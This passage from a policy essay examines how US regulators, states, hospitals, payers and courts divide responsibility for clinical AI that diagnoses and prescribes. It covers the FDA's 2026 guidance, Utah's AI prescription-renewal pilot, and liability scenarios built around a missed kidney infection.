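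The 2026 guidance is looser than the 2022 version, which treated software that gave only one recommendation as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. It has not defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026). But it has given examples, several of which Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, presented to developers in March:

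| What the software does for a clinician | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Suggests a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Directs patients with chronic low back pain to conservative care or a surgeon | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
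| Recommends where to send patients with acute back pain after an injury | Regulates as a device |
| Detects a possible stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm | Regulates as a device |

The FDA therefore tends to regulate AI used for urgent triage, reasoning that a clinician with little time to consider other information is more likely to rely on the machine. Arnold & Porter reported in January that the agency had removed its discussion of automation bias from the guidance, but automation bias is still listed in the March presentation as a reason for considering urgency and the level of automation.

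This is a sensible way to separate urgent from routine decisions, but the fourth criterion assumes that clinicians will not rely too much on a recommendation if they are able to review it. Because the test depends on what the developer intends, a tool does not automatically become a device when busy physicians accept its suggestions without reading them. The law therefore exempts some software from outside testing by relying on physician review, which missed many errors in the trials that gave physicians bad AI advice.

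The guidance is also not binding, and the FDA could change it again. The agency published it without first asking for public comment, and Arnold & Porter thinks opponents might challenge it in court for that reason.

### Options for generative AI

Developers of a chatbot that diagnoses patients by itself have less guidance. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, raises the possibility of assessing AI much as physicians are assessed, but it contains no proposed rules. The agency also left open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

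The paper would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, ranging from giving information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples of how AI functions rank. An AI that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such advice less directive. A function may also rank higher when patients use it, because they cannot check the output.

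The grid improves on a scale of autonomy alone, since the risk of an A3 task can range from trivial to deadly. But developers cannot yet use it to determine how much physician involvement a given product needs. As the law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA has not said which generative AI functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the agency's three existing device classes.

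The FDA also suggested comparing a device with a panel of clinicians or with the median clinician. Depending on the intended use, developers might test the clinician and AI together or the AI alone, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Testing them together would be a major improvement for products whose output a physician must approve before release, because it would show whether physicians remove more errors than they add. The physicians would need to review at the speed expected in a clinic, or the results would look better than actual practice.

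Another question in the paper is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product is released in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this. It argues that a study done before release covers only one version of a product and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Those are real problems, and rare harms are also hard to measure before release. But the first patients would bear more of the risk, and monitoring protects later patients only if someone finds out what happened to the earlier ones.

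The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Formal policy could still be months or years away. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later, and in the meantime shaped policy through decisions on individual products. If that happens again, the first few clearances may determine how much supervision later companies must provide.

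One possible precedent is UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational AI built around a fixed protocol, with a clinician supervising. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, which seems to conflict with this clearance unless UpDoc was not yet on sale or MedTech Dive did not count it. The clearance is a weak precedent for an AI that chooses a diagnosis without a protocol or a supervisor.

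### State control of medical practice

States license physicians and decide who may prescribe, so FDA clearance alone would not entitle an AI to write the woman's prescription. Mello (2026) notes in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that only licensed prescribers can renew a prescription, and pharmacists generally do not qualify. Utah worked around this by agreeing not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

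A state cannot waive federal law, however. Ravi Parikh, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen raised two questions about the pilot in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot*. The first is whether Doctronic's system should have gone through FDA review as a device, and the second is whether prescribing by AI conflicts with federal misbranding laws, which require a licensed practitioner to prescribe. If the answer to either is yes, Utah's permission would not be enough. Keeping a physician's name on each renewal may help with the misbranding question, but it is unclear whether that is enough if the physician has not read the case.

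State rules on AI are inconsistent. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) found that most regulations cover AI in all sectors and affect health care without mentioning it. A clinic may therefore have to work out for itself whether a general rule on automated decisions applies to a triage chatbot.

Lobbyists are pressing state legislatures for conflicting laws. The Cicero Institute's model bill would license clinical AI. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March proposed model laws that would bar AI from replacing a physician in prescribing or managing care. The resolution would also stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national body, from enabling independent licences for AI. If states split between the two approaches, the same AI could act alone in some states but not in others.

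A licensing board can suspend a physician who approves prescriptions carelessly, but it has no comparable power over a developer whose software no physician supervises. As physicians become involved in fewer individual cases, suspension, the board's main sanction, applies to fewer of the decisions that affect patients. Utah's board could write a letter objecting to the pilot but could not stop it.

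One state's choice may also spread. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Utah had allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines, and Doctronic was in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, warned in the article that people agree to one use of AI and soon end up with far more of it than they expected. She doesn't oppose the pilot, and thinks it deserves careful analysis because many patients struggle to reach a prescriber.

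### Hospitals and developers

A hospital has information that no regulator has, such as how many drafts its physicians must approve in an hour and whether anyone is free to see a patient the AI refers. It can require more review than the law does. Many health systems are uneasy about moving from "some human involvement" to "little-to-no human involvement", as PHTI's workshop participants put it, so they may keep a physician involved even where the evidence for doing so is weak.

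Not every hospital can use this freedom well. The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, wrote to the FDA about monitoring AI devices (AHA, 2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, it warned that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff and technical resources to manage complex AI, and asked that monitoring not be "overly burdensome". Hospitals have an interest in lighter duties, but the warning about small hospitals is plausible, and Nicholson Price, who does not share that interest, makes the same point.

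Developers know most about how their software fails, and their default settings often determine which patients reach a physician. But many build on another company's language model, and that company may change the model. The FDA says the maker of the finished device must evaluate the whole product. Under a voluntary scheme in the August paper, model companies could give the agency confidential information about training data, known failures in health care and planned updates, but the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" it.

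### Payment rules that assume a clinician

Payment rules can determine a physician's role even if no one has decided that the role improves care. PHTI's participants said that AI-assisted and AI-only care both need new payment models, since current payment rarely rewards the efficiency that autonomous tools might bring. If an insurer pays a clinic $80 for a visit with a clinician and nothing for one with an AI, the clinic has a strong reason to have a clinician sign every case, even if each signature takes ten seconds. Billing records would then show physician involvement in every case, though that involvement would do very little for patients.

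Prescription renewals show the opposite problem. Mello points out that patients who request renewals by email are asking prescribers for unpaid work. Because prescribers earn nothing for the time they spend checking each chart carefully, handing the task to an AI is attractive whether or not the AI does it better. Doctronic avoids insurers by charging patients directly.

Paying the same amount for an AI visit as for a physician's would remove the incentive to have physicians sign off on cases they haven't reviewed, but it would encourage clinics to drop physicians and keep the savings. A fixed yearly payment per patient would make the clinic bear some of the cost of a missed kidney infection. It would also reward the clinic for providing less care, so an insurer would need to track patients' outcomes as well.

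Insurers have their own reasons to prefer less physician time. They already use AI to help decide which treatments to cover, and Mello and colleagues think that neither insurers nor hospitals have done enough to ensure responsible use. The AMA wants insurers to disclose whether a qualified physician reviewed each decision, and to have new audits done when a model or its training data changes significantly. The AMA's argument for physician review is stronger for coverage decisions than for ordinary diagnosis, because the insurer saves money when an AI error leads it to deny coverage.

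### Professional bodies and patients

The AMA wants physicians to direct AI, but it has also said in its AI principles that it will keep lobbying to limit physicians' liability for using it (AMA). In October 2026, groups representing health care providers asked the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026).

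They are right that a physician cannot inspect a model's training data or test it on 10,000 patients. But a physician can notice a fever in the chart, so this argument does not excuse every missed error. The AMA's two aims, physician control and protection from liability, are also in tension. Parsons and Rodman argue that physicians should control decisions because a person who must answer for the result decides differently. That reason for giving physicians control weakens as the law shields them from more liability.

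Physicians already have some duties concerning the software. According to the AMA, a federal anti-discrimination rule requires them to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA opposed that part of the rule when the government proposed it. A physician in a small practice could ask a vendor how its AI performs for Black patients, but checking the answer would be much harder.

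A participant in PHTI's workshop noted that some patients will insist on speaking to their clinician before a change in treatment, while others distrust the health system and may prefer to deal with an AI. This is a good reason to offer a choice, but the choice means little if the AI answers now and the physician has no appointment for three weeks. Patients also can't set a safe level of oversight by choosing between products, because they rarely learn how often each product is wrong.

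### What courts have decided

An injured patient in the United States can bring two main kinds of claim. In a malpractice claim, she must show that a clinician's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this harmed her. In a product liability claim, she must show that a defect in the product, such as an unsafe design or an inadequate warning, harmed her. She may also have a claim against a hospital for its employees' mistakes or for its own carelessness in choosing or setting up the AI.

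Courts have not settled whether the company behind a prescribing AI bears the responsibility a signing physician normally would. Mello told Marketplace that this is "mostly because they have not been asked to yet", and that she saw little sign that such claims were coming. The shortage of claims is weak evidence of safety, since few autonomous services exist and a patient may not know that an AI made the mistake.

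According to PHTI, the clinician in charge has in the past been liable for the use of most medical technology. Its participants thought developers might have to accept liability for what their systems do autonomously before hospitals would allow more autonomy. Arnold & Porter expects liability for faulty products and misread results to remain an issue whether or not a product needs FDA review.

### One missed kidney infection, three arrangements

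Suppose the woman with burning urination and a mild fever has a kidney infection. She receives a drug that works only in the bladder, and four days later she is in intensive care. Under any oversight arrangement, she has to show that proper care on the first day would probably have kept her out of hospital. How hard it is to prove the rest of her claim depends on what the physician did. No court has decided a case quite like this, so the outcomes below are predictions from ordinary malpractice and product law.

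**The physician approves the AI's mistake.** The AI drafts a diagnosis of bladder infection and a physician accepts it. If the note records a fever, the physician is the easiest person to sue, because a reasonable physician would have considered a kidney infection. Arguing that the AI missed it too would be a poor defence. If the AI never asked about fever and wrote a note that looked complete, the physician can argue that nothing on the screen suggested a problem. The woman's lawyer would then look at the developer, which designed the interview, and at the clinic, which may have expected a decision every ninety seconds. She might recover damages from more than one of them, and they would dispute how much each should pay.

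**The physician overrides a correct AI.** The AI advises an examination today, but the physician prescribes the antibiotic instead. The developer has a strong defence because the AI's advice was right. The woman's lawyer has a written warning that the physician rejected, which looks damning in hindsight. But suppose the AI sends 100 women like her for examination and only 10 have a kidney infection. A physician who overrides it every time is right about 90 of them, and a court will see only a case from the other 10. Whether the override was reasonable should be judged by what the physician knew that morning.

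As a result, physicians may be reluctant to overrule an AI's cautious advice for fear of a lawsuit, even when they have good reason to, like the endocrinologist whose AI tool flagged a harmless cyst. They would wrongly override the AI less often, but their review would also spare fewer patients unnecessary hospital visits.

**No physician is involved.** The AI diagnoses a woman with a bladder infection and sends the prescription itself. No treating physician made the decision, so her main claims are against the developer and the clinic that deployed the AI. If the prescription carries a physician's name, as in Utah, she may also sue that physician, but it is unclear what a court would expect of someone who never saw the case.

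A court would first have to decide whether to judge the AI as a product or more like a professional, which affects what the patient must prove. For a malpractice claim, her lawyer can often work from one chart and an expert witness. To show that the AI's design is defective, the lawyer may need the developer's test results and records of how the AI treated thousands of other patients. The developer could reply that its AI misses fewer kidney infections than the median clinician, which might satisfy a regulator but would not help her. Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how the FDA's proposed comparison with an average clinician would fit with liability for harm.

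Removing the physician could therefore make her claim harder to win, even if everyone agrees the company should answer for its AI. One remedy would be a rule that the developer pays whenever its AI, working alone, departs from a published protocol and a patient is harmed. She would have to prove the departure and the harm, but not explain what went wrong inside the model. This rule would work better for a bladder infection than for vague stomach pain, which may have no protocol to depart from.

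### Insurance and the price of a review

Insurance can pay harmed patients even if a small company fails. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace. The protection such a policy gives patients depends on its limits and on what counts as a single event. If a bad software update harmed 500 patients, and a policy with a limit of $1 million per event treated the update as one event, the patients would receive an average of at most $2,000 each.

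Liability also affects whether a company pays for physician review in the first place. Let p be the chance that the AI makes a seriously harmful error in a case, d the share of those errors that a reviewing physician corrects, q the chance that a harmed patient wins compensation, and L the amount the company then pays. Leaving aside override errors, review saves the company money if

p × d × q × L > c

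where c is the cost of reviewing one case. Suppose the AI makes a harmful error in 1 of 10,000 cases, the physician corrects half of them, compensation is $1 million and review costs $10.

| Who pays, and how often | Company's average saving per case | Does a $10 review pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pays every harmed patient | $50 | Yes |
| Company pays one harmed patient in ten | $5 | No |
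| Approving physician bears all the liability | $0 | No |

The harm to patients is the same in all three rows. If few patients win compensation, the company has too little reason to pay for review, even when review would prevent harm worth five times its cost. If the physician bears the liability, the company may still want a physician in place, but more to absorb claims than to catch errors, and it would have no financial reason to give that physician enough time. The same is true of a clinic that can pass its liability to a contractor.

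### Ways to divide the decision

**A national minimum that hospitals can raise.** A national body would set the minimum evidence and supervision for each task, and hospitals could require more. The licence that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel propose works partly in this way. This arrangement fits the evidence reasonably well, since some AI faults are the same everywhere and others depend on a clinic's patients. The main objection is that small and rural hospitals may lack the expertise to set their own requirements. Regional centres could test AI for them, but would need funding.

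**Federal rules based on risk.** The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the FDA's two-axis grid. The Chamber, which represents device makers and AI companies among others, warns that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access or discourage investment. The grid is hard to apply because one conversation can move across it. A woman may ask about cranberry juice and mention ten minutes later that her chest hurts. The FDA's answer is to judge a product on realistic conversations instead of its opening purpose, which is sensible but requires much more testing. Federal rules also could not ensure that a clinic's physicians read what they approve.

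**A law requiring a physician's approval** gives every patient a named person to hold responsible. The signature is easy to check, though it is much harder to tell whether anyone thought about the case. Statutes also tend to stay in force after the evidence behind them has changed. If an AI improved until review added more errors than it removed, the law would still require review until legislators changed it, and physicians' associations would likely oppose the change.

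Making developers liable when their AI acts alone would give them a financial reason to fix its errors, which they can do in every copy of the model. But developers do not control how clinics use the AI. A clinic might switch off the questions about fever to shorten the interview, or ignore the AI's referrals for two days. A developer that paid for every missed infection might also protect itself by sending nearly everyone to hospital, since needless visits seldom lead to claims. One compromise is to hold developers liable for errors within the approved use, and clinics liable for changes they make and referrals they fail to act on. That would require a reliable record of each version, setting and handover, and a patient's lawyer would need access to it.

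Temporary permission from a state, as in Utah's sandbox, can produce evidence that laboratory tests can't, and the state can end it if patients are harmed. The objection is that the office that invited the company also judges the results, and has some reason to want the sandbox to succeed. An independent evaluator with access to the raw records would help, particularly if the state published, before the first patient enrolled, the conditions for removing physicians from the process.
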